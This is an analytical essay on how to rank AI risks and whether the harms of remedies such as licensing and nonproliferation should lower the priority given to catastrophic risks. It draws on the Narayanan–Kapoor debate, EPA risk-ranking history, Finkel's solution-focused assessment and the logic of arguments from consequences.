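# Ranking AI Risks by the Harms of Their Remedies

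## What the skeptics argue about AI risks and their remedies

Governments, companies and charities cannot address every danger of artificial intelligence (AI) at once, so they rank them. Many researchers and some heads of AI companies rank two dangers highest: that AI will help someone kill very large numbers of people, and that AI systems will escape human control. Others object to this ranking, partly because of the policies that usually come with it. They argue that requiring developers to get permission before training a powerful model, or forbidding them to publish one, would leave the technology in the hands of a few companies and governments, and might leave everyone else worse defended. They see these harms as a reason not to rank those two dangers first.

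The best-known statement of the objection is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, which will change society deeply over decades and which people can keep under control. They reject the label "AI skeptics" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published in their newsletter. The label fits them only in the narrow sense that they doubt catastrophe should head the list of AI risks.

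### The terms of the debate

*Catastrophic risks* are the dangers that people will misuse AI to cause mass casualties and that AI systems will escape human control. One example would be a terrorist group making a pathogen with a model's help. *Systemic risks* are harms that arise from AI's wide use in society rather than from a single disaster, such as a government using AI to watch its whole population.

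A *remedy* is any policy meant to reduce a risk, whether it restricts AI or strengthens defences. *Nonproliferation* policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls on the chips that train it. *Licensing* is a form of nonproliferation that forbids anyone to build, release or export a model without official permission. The United States did something similar in June 2026. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, recounts that the White House put export controls on Mythos and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's *frontier models* (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time). The controls covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic found them so hard to comply with that it withdrew both models. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Lawfare, a publication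 on law and national security.

Nonproliferation can also mean a ban on *open-weight models*, such as the 2023 language model Falcon. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model and change it. Nobody can take the weights back afterwards. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, concedes that developers lose control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

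*Resilience* is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm from any source and recover. An email filter that catches fraudulent messages adds to resilience because it works whether a person or a model wrote them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar idea, "societal adaptation", which means reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to restricting what developers build, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor present resilience largely as a replacement for such restrictions.

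### Four premises against nonproliferation

The case that Narayanan and Kapoor make in 2025 comes down to these claims:

1. Restriction is hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, since many organizations share their code, data and training methods. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and as training takes less computing power, catching them takes ever more intrusive surveillance.
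2. Restriction concentrates the market. With fewer companies able to offer powerful models, competition falls.
3. Restriction creates single points of failure. When many applications run on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that ran Microsoft Windows. A society that counts on scarcity also has little to fall back on if someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary trains its own.
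4. Restriction draws attention from defences nearer the harm. A model that receives a request for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender works in marketing or is after somebody's password. The mail filter, the browser and the operating system are better places to stop the attack.

They conclude that nonproliferation, with limited exceptions, lowers resilience and so worsens the risks of AI in the long run.

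Not all of these claims describe harms. Weak enforcement only means that the remedy achieves little. Concentration is a systemic harm. Single points of failure and neglected defences would add to the catastrophic risks themselves, so they are the most damaging objections if they are true. Even someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe would have to answer them.

The claims about enforcement and concentration are in some tension, because a rule that nobody obeys cannot concentrate a market. They are consistent if law-abiding companies comply while criminals and hostile states do not, which seems to be what the essay assumes. But a critic must then use the same rate of compliance to estimate both the competition lost and the attacks prevented. Assuming strict compliance for the first and hardly any for the second biases the comparison against the rule.

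How much the enforcement premise proves also depends on what the restriction is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. This matters for terrorism because a model that can help a novice make smallpox is dangerous even if better models exist, and a policy that tries to keep that ability scarce forever will have to watch more and more people. Controls on large numbers of advanced chips look much more workable when the aim is to keep track of who trains the most capable systems. The premise is therefore strong against long-term nonproliferation as a defense against terrorists,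 but considerably weaker against measures aimed at the few developers at the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor would resist this conclusion, since they consider even the cost of state-of-the-art training insignificant for states and well-funded organizations, though that still leaves a fairly short list of organizations to watch.

### From the 2023 post to the 2026 essay

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), a post on the pair's newsletter, already made most of the argument when companies and researchers were first proposing licences for advanced models. Its evidence that licensing would be hard to enforce is the falling cost of training. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a constant level of performance became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, then among the most capable open models, was trained on 384 chips over 60 days, which the post estimates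 cost under a million dollars. (At the cloud prices it cites, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, the total would be about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so the estimate assumes a price near the low end.) The post concludes that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most.

The post is more specific than the later essay about what concentration would do. If every employer screens applications with the same model, a candidate it rejects once is rejected everywhere. A handful of providers would decide what chatbots may talk about, and the opinions those chatbots express could shift the views of millions of users. Companies that had won a licensing regime could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. The post also includes the risk of a security flaw shared by many applications, later called the "single point of failure". All of these except the security flaw are systemic harms, and the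 post does not estimate how large any of them would be.

Others made similar arguments, and the most alarmed version came from Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the gap between people who hold a full model and people who may only use it through a controlled service such as ChatGPT. Those who hold the model can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one. Howard argues that this gives everyone who wants power a reason to steal the weights, buy their way in or take over the licensing body, which he thinks might become the most powerful group in the world.

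Howard's essay and Narayanan and Kapoor's both treat concentration as the central harm, but they disagree about when it matters most. If AI levels off as a significant but limited technology, Howard says, licensing would be unnecessary and might let some companies capture their regulator, "but we can live with it". He thinks licensing would be disastrous only if AI grows enormously powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor say that drastic intervention does its damage if AI turns out to be normal, and they grant that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence.

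Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, also from 2023, is milder. Its more than 1,800 signatories include Narayanan and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. They admit that people can abuse open models, but reply that the same is true of closed ones. They call the idea that tight proprietary control is the *only* protection against society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". A person could agree with that and still favour some controls, and the signatories say they differ over how developers should manage and release open models.

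In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had asked whether AI is normal at all, and leaned towards stronger government action on its dangers. The reply sets out a test for when an intervention counts as extraordinary, and relies more than before on the nuclear comparison. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as far as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to closed models, then perhaps the movement of researchers.

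The essay also concedes that AI poses misuse risks. It calls American controls on chip exports a modest intervention, says that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time, and allows that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". But in 2023 its authors thought restriction could provide a few years, and they now put the gap between frontier models and publicly available ones at a few months. This makes their case for spending on resilience more urgent and any delay less useful.

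More people took up the argument in the spring and summer of 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April and said the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, some commentators called for limits on open weights. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that such limits could weaken readiness against cyberattacks. The Stimson Center commentary repeats the charges about concentration and neglected defences, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The open-weights letter that Microsoft published in July also refers to single points of failure. Many of its signatories sell chips, hosting or products that do better when open models are plentiful, so the letter shows how far the argument has spread but does little to support it.

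### The ranking and the bioterror passage

Narayanan and Kapoor do not say in their 2025 text that they rank catastrophic risks low because the remedies are bad.

Part III of the essay ranks the risks of AI after going through them kind by kind, ending with the systemic ones, which include entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. It says that "if AI is normal technology," these become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. The essay bases this conditional claim on how systemic harms arise, not on policy. They come from people and organizations who use AI to pursue their own interests, and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has.

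The essay's argument against nonproliferation, in Part IV, has its own premises, so a reader can accept it and reject the ranking. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a rebuttal of the essay, comes close to doing this. It argues that the premise of normality is deeply wrong and that a low probability does not by itself determine a risk's importance when the harm would be enormous. It names biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic danger. However, it grants that the essay's conclusions about resilience and decentralization can hold without the premise.

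The ranking depends on the claim that AI is normal, and for misuse that claim gives less support than it seems to. Much of the essay's case for normality is that organizations are slow to adopt new tools. In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker does not have to go through that process. The low ranking of AI-assisted attacks then depends on a separate claim, that defenders can keep pace with attackers, and how well that claim holds varies by field. Software companies can test their own code with the same tools hackers use, but the equivalent for a city facing a new pathogen is less clear.

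Only a short passage on bioterror in Part IV connects the ranking with the attack on nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they argue that this makes bioterror no more "an AI risk" than an internet risk, given how much information about bioweapons is already online. In their view, the defences that work against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work when terrorists have AI. They add that recasting existing risks as AI risks and putting AI-specific mitigations first would be "highly counterproductive".

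The essay uses a fact about remedies to decide what counts as an AI risk. It excludes bioterror because the best defence against it is not an AI policy. This is a sensible way to divide up work, since the people who screen orders for synthetic DNA are probably better placed to stop an attack than the people who train chatbots. But it fails as a way to measure danger. If models make a successful attack more likely, the increase is an effect of AI, wherever the best defence lies. The same goes for the internet, which presumably did add to the risk. The information already online affects how *large* AI's contribution is, and estimating its size requires evidence about what models add to that information. Leaving bioterror out of a ranking of AI risks on the essay's grounds lowers the catastrophic total without showing that anyone is safer.

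The authors do not want less effort against bioterror. Just before the "counterproductive" remark, they repeat a long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in pandemic prevention, and say they would welcome any urgency that worry about AI adds.

### What the harms of a remedy count against

If everything the skeptics say about nonproliferation is true, it might be a reason to reject that policy and address the danger another way. It might also be a reason to give the danger lower priority, where priority means the net good that the next unit of effort against it can do with the best available remedy. Or it might be taken as a reason to doubt that the danger exists, although a remedy's harms are not evidence of that.

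The texts overwhelmingly support the policy reading. Part IV of the 2025 essay and all of the 2026 essay are arguments about what governments should do. Toner's piece is the clearest evidence that the policy argument doesn't depend on doubting the danger. Toner accepts that AI could soon make attacks that kill thousands or millions of people much easier and that someone will attempt them, but still rejects indefinite nonproliferation as ineffective and damaging to freedom. Toner instead proposes using the months or years before an ability spreads to build defences, and lengthening that interval with limited delays. Toner does not extend the argument to loss of control, where people have no comparable experience of adapting.

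None of these skeptics argues that the danger is small because the remedies are bad. Howard could not, since the harm he fears from licensing arises only if AI becomes as powerful as the worriers expect. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger, but for other reasons. In the 2025 guide, their main argument about safety is that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that such control isn't especially hard. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) criticizes the quality of the forecasts. The 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system acts against its makers' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero, as further measurement did for an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth.

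The essay leaves room for the belief reading in one respect. Its opening explains that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about future AI and a prescription for how to treat it. The harms of nonproliferation are a good reason to accept the prescription, but not the prediction. Because the ranking depends on the whole phrase, a reader persuaded that people should treat AI as normal may feel entitled to conclude that catastrophic risks matter less, though only the description and the prediction could support that conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake in the sentence that states the ranking, but their wording makes it easy for others to make.

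The priority reading has more support. The clearest example is *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), which replies to a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They deny that it is one, mostly for reasons of timing and likelihood: other harms are already here, and a malicious person using AI will be dangerous well before a rogue AI is. But they also object that a focus on extinction might worsen the likelier risks, because the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed regulations that would entrench their own power. The harm a remedy might do is therefore one of their several reasons for giving extinction risk a lower priority.

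Narayanan and Kapoor lean the same way in the bioterror passage when they warn against "prioritizing AI-specific mitigations", but this lowers the priority of one class of mitigations, not the priority of the risk itself. A risk's priority depends on the best remedy available, and they believe they have a good one in resilience: better screening of synthetic biology orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to defeat both. If they are right that these measures work and that governments have neglected them, further effort against AI-assisted bioterror would do a great deal of good, and the risk belongs higher on the list than their essay puts it.

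## Deciding what is being ranked: dangers, priorities or policies

Anyone ranking AI risks must first decide what the list contains and what puts one entry above another. AI-assisted bioterrorism could come first because it threatens the most lives, because the next million dollars would do the most good there, or because a good policy against it is ready. A doctor faces the same choice with a patient who has both an incurable cancer and appendicitis. The cancer is the greater danger, but the appendicitis needs treatment tonight, and the doctor must still choose between surgery and antibiotics. The side effects of antibiotics matter to that last choice, and perhaps to how urgently the doctor acts, but not to how dangerous the cancer is.

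### Three lists

A list of dangers orders them by size, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by how bad it would be, before any new remedy. If *p* is the probability that the harm occurs in some period and *L* is the loss when it does, the size is

*S* = *p* × *L*.

This formula does not include the harm a remedy does. If licensing frontier models would leave two companies in control of the industry, that would be a serious objection to licensing, but it would not change how likely a terrorist is to make a pathogen with a model's help, or how many people the pathogen would kill.

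Two cases look like exceptions. The first is harm from policies already in force, which are part of the baseline (what would happen without the new remedy). If a government has licensed models for years and competition has withered, concentration of power should be listed and sized as a separate danger, not deducted from the size of bioterrorism. The second is a harmful reaction to a disaster. For example, a government might respond to an AI-assisted massacre with permanent mass surveillance. Since the attack would have caused that harm, it belongs in *L* and makes the danger larger.

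A list of priorities orders risks by how much good the next unit of effort can do. For each remedy *r*, the analyst estimates

*G*(*r*) = the fall in *S* + other benefits − harms and costs,

all per unit of effort, and the risk's priority is the highest *G*(*r*) that any remedy reaches. Harms belong here, but only those of the remedy that wins. If screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best use of the next million dollars against bioterrorism, the harms of licensing do not lower the priority of bioterrorism at all, because nobody has to license anything. They would lower it if licensing were still the best remedy after its harms. And because only the next unit of effort counts, a large danger on which governments already spend heavily can rank below a smaller one that they have ignored. The first two lists can therefore put the same dangers in a different order.

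A list of policies ranks actions, such as licensing, export controls or faster vaccine production, by their net benefit, which includes all of a policy's good and bad effects compared with the baseline. Several policies can address the same danger, and a policy such as faster vaccine production can address more than one, since it helps whether a pathogen comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat. Because this ranking counts all of a policy's harms, the skeptics' case against nonproliferation applies in full.

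Mixing the lists can lead an analyst to count the same harm twice. For example, an analyst might rank bioterrorism lower because the licensing meant to prevent it would concentrate power, then list concentration of power as a systemic risk and rank it higher by assuming that licensing is in place.

The word "priority" makes these rankings easy to confuse, because a top priority can be the most alarming problem, the one to work on next, or the measure to adopt first. The 2023 statement on extinction from AI could be read in any of these senses, and its critics responded partly about the size of the risk and partly about policy. A reader could agree that extinction is among the largest dangers and still doubt that the next dollar or the next law would do much to reduce it. Two people who agree on all the facts can still argue over whether catastrophic risk is "the priority" because they mean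 different things by the word.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

In effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, people often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. One common version turns these into factors that multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent more resources) × (percent more resources per extra dollar).

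When the three factors are multiplied, the units in the middle cancel. The first factor, importance, grows with the size of the danger. The second is tractability. The third is neglectedness, which is higher when a field spends less. An extra million dollars adds 10 percent to a field that spends ten million a year, but only 0.1 percent to one that spends a billion.

The product of the three factors measures priority, so a remedy's harms should lower it without changing importance. Some harms worsen the danger the remedy is meant to reduce, as when licensing leaves many applications dependent on one model with one flaw. These harms lower tractability because less of the problem is solved. Other harms, such as lost competition and freedom, are not part of the bioterrorism problem, so "percent solved" does not include them and the analyst has to subtract them from the product. The result can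 then be negative, which is impossible when only multiplying three positive factors. An analyst who only scores each problem from 1 to 10 on the three factors therefore omits the harms that skeptics of licensing worry about most.

### Separating the assessment of risk from its management

Regulators of pollution and toxic chemicals in the United States argued for decades about which of these lists should guide them. Their first dispute was a narrower one over whether the scientists who estimate a risk should be kept apart from the officials who decide what to do about it. After bitter fights over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress had the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, study that question. The council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book.

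Its committee defined *risk assessment* as using facts to define the health effects of exposure to something hazardous. *Risk management* means weighing policy alternatives, and it includes engineering, economic, social and political concerns. An assessor of a chemical asks whether it causes an illness, how the probability of illness changes with the dose, how much of it people take in, and what risk results, with what uncertainty. Assessors may estimate exposure before or after controls, so they can estimate how much a control would reduce the risk. The manager considers the control's price and its side effects on the economy.

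The committee told agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities. One reason was the fear that policy would distort the science, which had gaps large enough to allow it. Scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans and had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances. The committee also described an imbalance among the people who try to influence an agency. Companies that will pay for a rule know who they are and can give concrete figures, but the people whose lives the rule will save can rarely be identified. This imbalance only partly applies to AI. A developer can calculate the cost of a licence application, and nobody can identify the attack that licensing prevented, but the victims of concentrated power are also hard to identify.

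The Red Book rejected a separate organization for risk assessment, arguing that assessors and managers need to talk to each other and that moving assessors elsewhere would not add to what they know. It also accepted that assessment itself involves policy choices, such as which mathematical model to use to estimate risks at low doses when the only data come from high ones. It called for agencies to settle such choices in advance, in written guidelines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still describes the Red Book's principles as part of its practice.

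### The EPA ranks its problems

The Red Book was mainly about assessing one hazard at a time. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA's own staff compared nearly everything the agency might work on, and the result is about as close as any government has come to ranking dangers purely by size. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the office that published the study, described how they did it in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

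About 75 managers and experts spent roughly nine months on the work. They divided the environment into 31 problem areas, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites, and ranked them separately for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as haze and corroded buildings. They did not try to combine the four rankings or decide which kind of harm mattered most. They found less data than they had hoped. For example, they had reasonably good figures for about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which suggested a moderately high risk. But hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category, and the group had to guess whether the 30 accounted for only a small part of the risk or were the most dangerous ones.

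No problem ranked high on all four kinds of risk or low on all four. Ordinary air pollutants, depletion of the ozone layer and pesticides ranked relatively high on most of them. Indoor radon ranked high for health and low for ecology, while global warming did the reverse. The finding that caused the most trouble was that the EPA was putting a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which ranked medium or low, and little into radon, other indoor air pollution or global warming. Its efforts followed public opinion more closely than they followed the experts' estimates. Polls at the time found high concern about chemical waste and low concern about global warming.

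The study left out how far anyone could control each risk, economically or technically, so a remedy's cost could not affect a rank. It also left out the benefits of the activities that caused the risks, whether the risks were voluntary or fair, and whether the law gave the EPA any power over them. Morgenstern said that ignoring controllability kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the staff who took part, because the results could not translate directly into recommended priorities.

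The experts also measured the risk that remained with existing controls in place. Some problems, such as industrial pollution of rivers, ranked low because the agency had worked on them for years, and they might well have grown again if it had stopped. The ranking could therefore suggest where to add effort, but not where the agency could safely reduce it.

Morgenstern admitted that a full guide to priorities would need the cost of reducing each risk as well as its size. He still thought the EPA should shift effort towards large, neglected risks. He supposed that an agency's first steps on any problem are usually the most cost-effective. He also supposed that for a large risk these steps are likely to be very good value even if ordinary regulation can't reduce it, because they include research, public education and preparing legislation. This is probably the best argument for using a list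 of sizes as a list of priorities, but as he said himself, it is a supposition, and it has no supporting analysis. It also applies only to neglected problems, so it gives no reason to put more effort into a large danger that already has ample funding.

### "Worst things first"

*Reducing Risk* (1990), by the EPA's Science Advisory Board, followed up on the agency's 1987 ranking. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, had asked the board, a panel of outside scientists and engineers, to check that ranking and to look for strategies that would work well against particular problems or against many at once. In EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), Reilly complained that the agency had chased each new problem as it appeared. He wanted to use risk as a common measure to tell serious environmental problems from minor ones. He summarized the board's central recommendation as targeting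 "the most promising opportunities for reducing the most serious risks".

That phrase combines two lists, the most serious risks and the risks with promising remedies. It is good advice when the lists match, but it doesn't help when a grave danger has no good remedy or a modest danger has an excellent one.

Better analysis alone could not have brought the EPA's spending into line with risk, because the agency could not choose how to spend much of its money. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, traced part of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which left the EPA little room to set priorities across problems. The Congressional Research Service (1994) reported that many people supported legislation requiring the agency to analyse the risks of environmental problems and the economics of its rules. The EPA's supporters replied that it had done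 both for major regulations for over a decade. People who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection used *Unfinished Business* to support their case, even though the study had deliberately left costs out.

The two camps met in November 1992 at a conference in Annapolis, Maryland. Resources for the Future published the papers as *Worst Things First?* (1994), edited by Finkel and Golding. Those who favoured comparing risks hoped to stop lurching from one month's crisis to the next. Their opponents doubted that risk assessment was adequate for setting priorities at all. *Worst Things First?* showed that political and social groups strongly resisted using risk assessment alone, and that risk estimates were poorly suited to fine-tuning policy. Some of the resistance was moral. One environmental newsletter of the 1990s compared those who calculate how much carcinogen industry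 may put into the water to people who keep the trains to the death camps running on time.

The rule in the book's title turns a list of dangers into a work plan. The rule works if effort spent on larger dangers also tends to achieve more. Morgenstern suspected that it did, at least for dangers that had received no work yet, but nobody had shown it.

### Starting with the solutions

The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008), which advised the EPA on improving its risk assessments, was the most thorough attempt to settle the matter. It kept the Red Book's distinction between assessing and managing risks, but rejected the idea that assessors should not be told what decision their work is for, calling it a misreading of the Red Book.

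Under the traditional procedure, an agency that learns of a possible hazard first asks how likely and how serious the harm is. The committee wanted it to ask first what could be done. Officials, experts and the affected public would draw up the options, usually including doing nothing. Assessors would then estimate the risk under existing conditions and how each option would lower or raise it. Managers would weigh the results against cost and other concerns only after that. The managers' preferences were "in no way" to influence the estimates.

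The committee's best argument for this order concerns uncertainty. Suppose a chemical poses a risk *X* with probability *p* and is otherwise harmless. An assessor who studies the chemical alone may report a "best estimate" of *pX*, and an official may then regulate as if the risk were exactly *pX*, when it is actually either *X* or zero. An assessor who also considers the options would report that one option is best if the risk is *X* and another if it is zero. Working out how each option turns out in each case and then averaging the results is coherent, though ethically controversial. Averaging the cases first and then choosing an option to suit the average is a mistake. The two methods agree if an option's net benefit rises linearly with the risk, but they can disagree if, say, a precaution is worthless below some threshold.

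Adam Finkel, who had served on the committee, went further in 2011. He proposed asking how good the available solutions are before asking how bad the problem is. He expected this to stop studies from dragging on, since analysts would need to know only enough to choose between solutions. He also expected it to lead to more decisions that reduce risk, and to make analysts more likely to spot solutions that address several risks at once.

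*Channeling Synthetic Biology Through "Solution-Focused Risk Assessment"* (Finkel, 2014) contrasts two ways of assessing plastic water bottles. A traditional assessor asks what concentration of each of five chemicals to allow in the bottles. A solution-focused assessor asks how people could have cold drinking water while buying and throwing away perhaps 29 billion fewer bottles a year. Finkel acknowledged several influences, including the Copenhagen Consensus, a project of Bjørn Lomborg's that ranks solutions instead of problems.

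He and his colleagues then tried the method on new technologies, including mosquitoes engineered with a lethal gene to reduce dengue fever. They compared the risks of releasing the mosquitoes, such as a short-term spike in transmission, with the drawbacks of the alternatives. Pesticides can poison people and wildlife, nets work less well, and a vaccine was not yet available. Finkel, Trump and colleagues (2018) later published a comparison for the dengue mosquito in *A "solution-focused" comparative risk assessment of conventional and synthetic biology approaches*. A proposal that looks alarming by itself may look better when compared with the disease it would prevent and the chemicals it would replace.

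The method makes the side effects of remedies explicit, and Finkel thought regulators were often oblivious to them. He was also suspicious of side effects that an industry announces when it is about to be regulated. Users of the solvent methylene chloride had warned that limits on it would push them towards flammable substitutes. Finkel counted 46 accidents with one such substitute, acetone, in the United States between 1990 and 2004. None occurred in uses where methylene chloride had been the solvent, and the overall accident rate fell after the rule. But another substitute, 1-bromopropane, which manufacturers promoted once the rule was in place, turned out to damage nerves and cause cancer in animals.

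### Objections to solutions first

Analysts who start by asking how good the solutions are may overlook a danger that has no known solution. In 1987, global warming ranked near the top for ecological damage because the ranking was by size, even though public concern was low, the EPA was doing little about it and there was no cheap remedy. A ranking of solutions made that year might have had little to list for it.

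A defender of Finkel can reply that research is a solution too. Suppose a research programme costs *c* and has probability *q* of finding a remedy that would remove a share *f* of a danger of size *S*, while doing harm *h*. If the remedy would be worth using, the expected value of the research is

*q* × (*f* × *S* − *h*) − *c*.

This keeps an unsolved danger on the list if *S* is large enough. But *S* is the size of the danger, so someone still has to estimate how bad the problem is. The values of *q* and *f* are also guesses when nobody has done the research. A cautious analyst who enters only well-tested remedies will in effect set *q* to zero. The danger then attracts no research money, so nobody ever develops a remedy.

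The National Research Council's 2008 committee foresaw part of this. It granted that an agency may not know at first whether a problem is big enough to need a remedy or whether a remedy exists, and said assessors could still study a problem just to learn its size. It wanted them to keep "one eye continually on problems and one on interventions". That is a fair answer for the committee's version of the method, but it gives up much of what was distinctive in the stronger version.

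Another difficulty is that whoever draws up the list of options can decide the result by leaving some out. The committee proposed that the EPA respond in writing to every option that anyone suggests, either by evaluating it or by explaining why another option is better in every respect. It noted that officials could already rig the choice under the old system by asking assessors to study a single preselected option. It also discussed the worry that people who know the options will bias their estimates of the danger, and relied on published assumptions and independent review to guard against this. It argued that comparing many options would add relatively little work, because most of the labour goes into building the first model.

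There is little evidence on whether starting with solutions leads to better decisions. *An expanded conceptual framework for solution-focused management of chemical pollution*, a European proposal for rivers and other waters, recommends evaluating options alongside the risks, not instead of them, and notes that few scientific publications have demonstrated the approach in practical risk assessments. The older approach has not been shown to lead to better decisions either. *Unfinished Business* exposed neglected dangers, but nobody knows how much harm the EPA would have prevented by following it.

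### Two ways to make a list of AI risks

A list of AI risks modeled on *Unfinished Business* would contain only dangers, ranked by how large they are with today's safeguards in place. Bioterrorism might rank lower than people expect because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and suppliers screen DNA orders. A low rank would not be a reason to stop doing either. The harms of licensing could affect only the entry for concentration of power, and only where licensing already exists. Loss of control would rank the same whether or not anyone knew how to prevent it.

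Such a list might also have no single top risk. The EPA's experts would not add cancers to damaged wetlands, and AI experts might likewise refuse to add deaths to lost liberties. Catastrophic risks could then rank first by deaths and mass surveillance first by lost liberties. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systemic risks are "far more important", like the opposite claim, requires a further judgment about how to weigh freedom or equality against lives.

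A list that followed Finkel's approach would start from what people want to achieve. The people compiling it would ask how biologists can get a model's help without a terrorist getting it too, rather than how much a model may know about pathogens. The options might include vetting users, screening DNA orders, licensing developers and doing nothing. Each option would be judged by its own harms, so the skeptics' objections would count fully against licensing and not at all against screening. A developer of closed models and a seller of chips would probably propose different options, so the committee's rule about written answers is worth copying.

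Loss of control would fall furthest in the ranking under this method, because its proposed remedies are less well tested than vaccines or software patches. It would stay on the list only if the list's makers included research, monitoring and temporary delay as separate entries and made some estimate of the danger's size to value them. The committee's point about averages also applies here. If keeping control of advanced AI could prove either very hard or fairly easy, the remedy that suits the average may suit neither case, and the next dollar might be best spent finding out which is true.

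## Whether a remedy's cost may affect belief in the danger

A remedy's harms don't change the size of a danger, but they can distort people's estimates of it. Someone who dreads the licensing of AI models may conclude that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and might have thought it likelier if the only proposed remedy had been faster vaccine production. None of the skeptics discussed so far defends this inference, but people can easily make it without noticing. It also resembles a respectable idea in the philosophy of science, that the harm a mistake would do should affect how much evidence a person asks for.

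### Arguments about actions and arguments about facts

An *argument from consequences* supports its conclusion by pointing to good or bad results. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009), sets out the negative form: if someone brings about A, bad consequences will plausibly follow, so nobody should bring about A. A doctor argues this way when telling a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure. Walton considers such arguments reasonable but provisional. A listener can ask how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports them, and whether there are good consequences to weigh against the bad. Aristotle noticed that both sides of a dispute can use the form. Education, for example, makes people wise but also makes others envy them.

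One argument of this form is that governments should not license AI models because licensing would concentrate the market. Walton's questions suit this argument well. We can ask how much concentration would follow, what evidence supports that prediction, and how many attacks licensing would prevent. Walton also describes a closely related pattern, reasoning from a goal to a means, which raises the question of whether another action would reach the same goal. For example, screening DNA orders might also prevent bioterrorism.

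An argument from consequences fails when its conclusion is a factual claim. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, call this the *argumentum ad consequentiam* and treat it as a fallacy in every case, because how good or bad a result would be has no bearing on whether a description is true. In one of their examples, German soldiers captured at Stalingrad told Soviet interrogators that they had to believe Germany would win, because otherwise there was no point in going on. The argument that AI can't be that dangerous because licensing would be a disaster has the same structure.

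A remedy's high cost can affect a forecast, but it tends to make the disaster more likely rather than less. If the only effective remedy for a danger is very expensive or very unpopular, governments are less likely to adopt it.

Walton explains how a reasonable argument can become a fallacy mid-conversation. In a *persuasion dialogue*, people try to settle whether a claim is true, and whoever asserts it has to prove it. In a *deliberation*, they try to decide what to do. People often move between the two for good reasons, as when legislators debating a dam stop to ask engineers what it would cost. The move is illegitimate when the new conversation blocks the old one. Suppose someone asks an expert panel how likely an AI-assisted attack is, and a member answers that licensing would ruin small companies. The remark may be true and important, but it doesn't answer the question.

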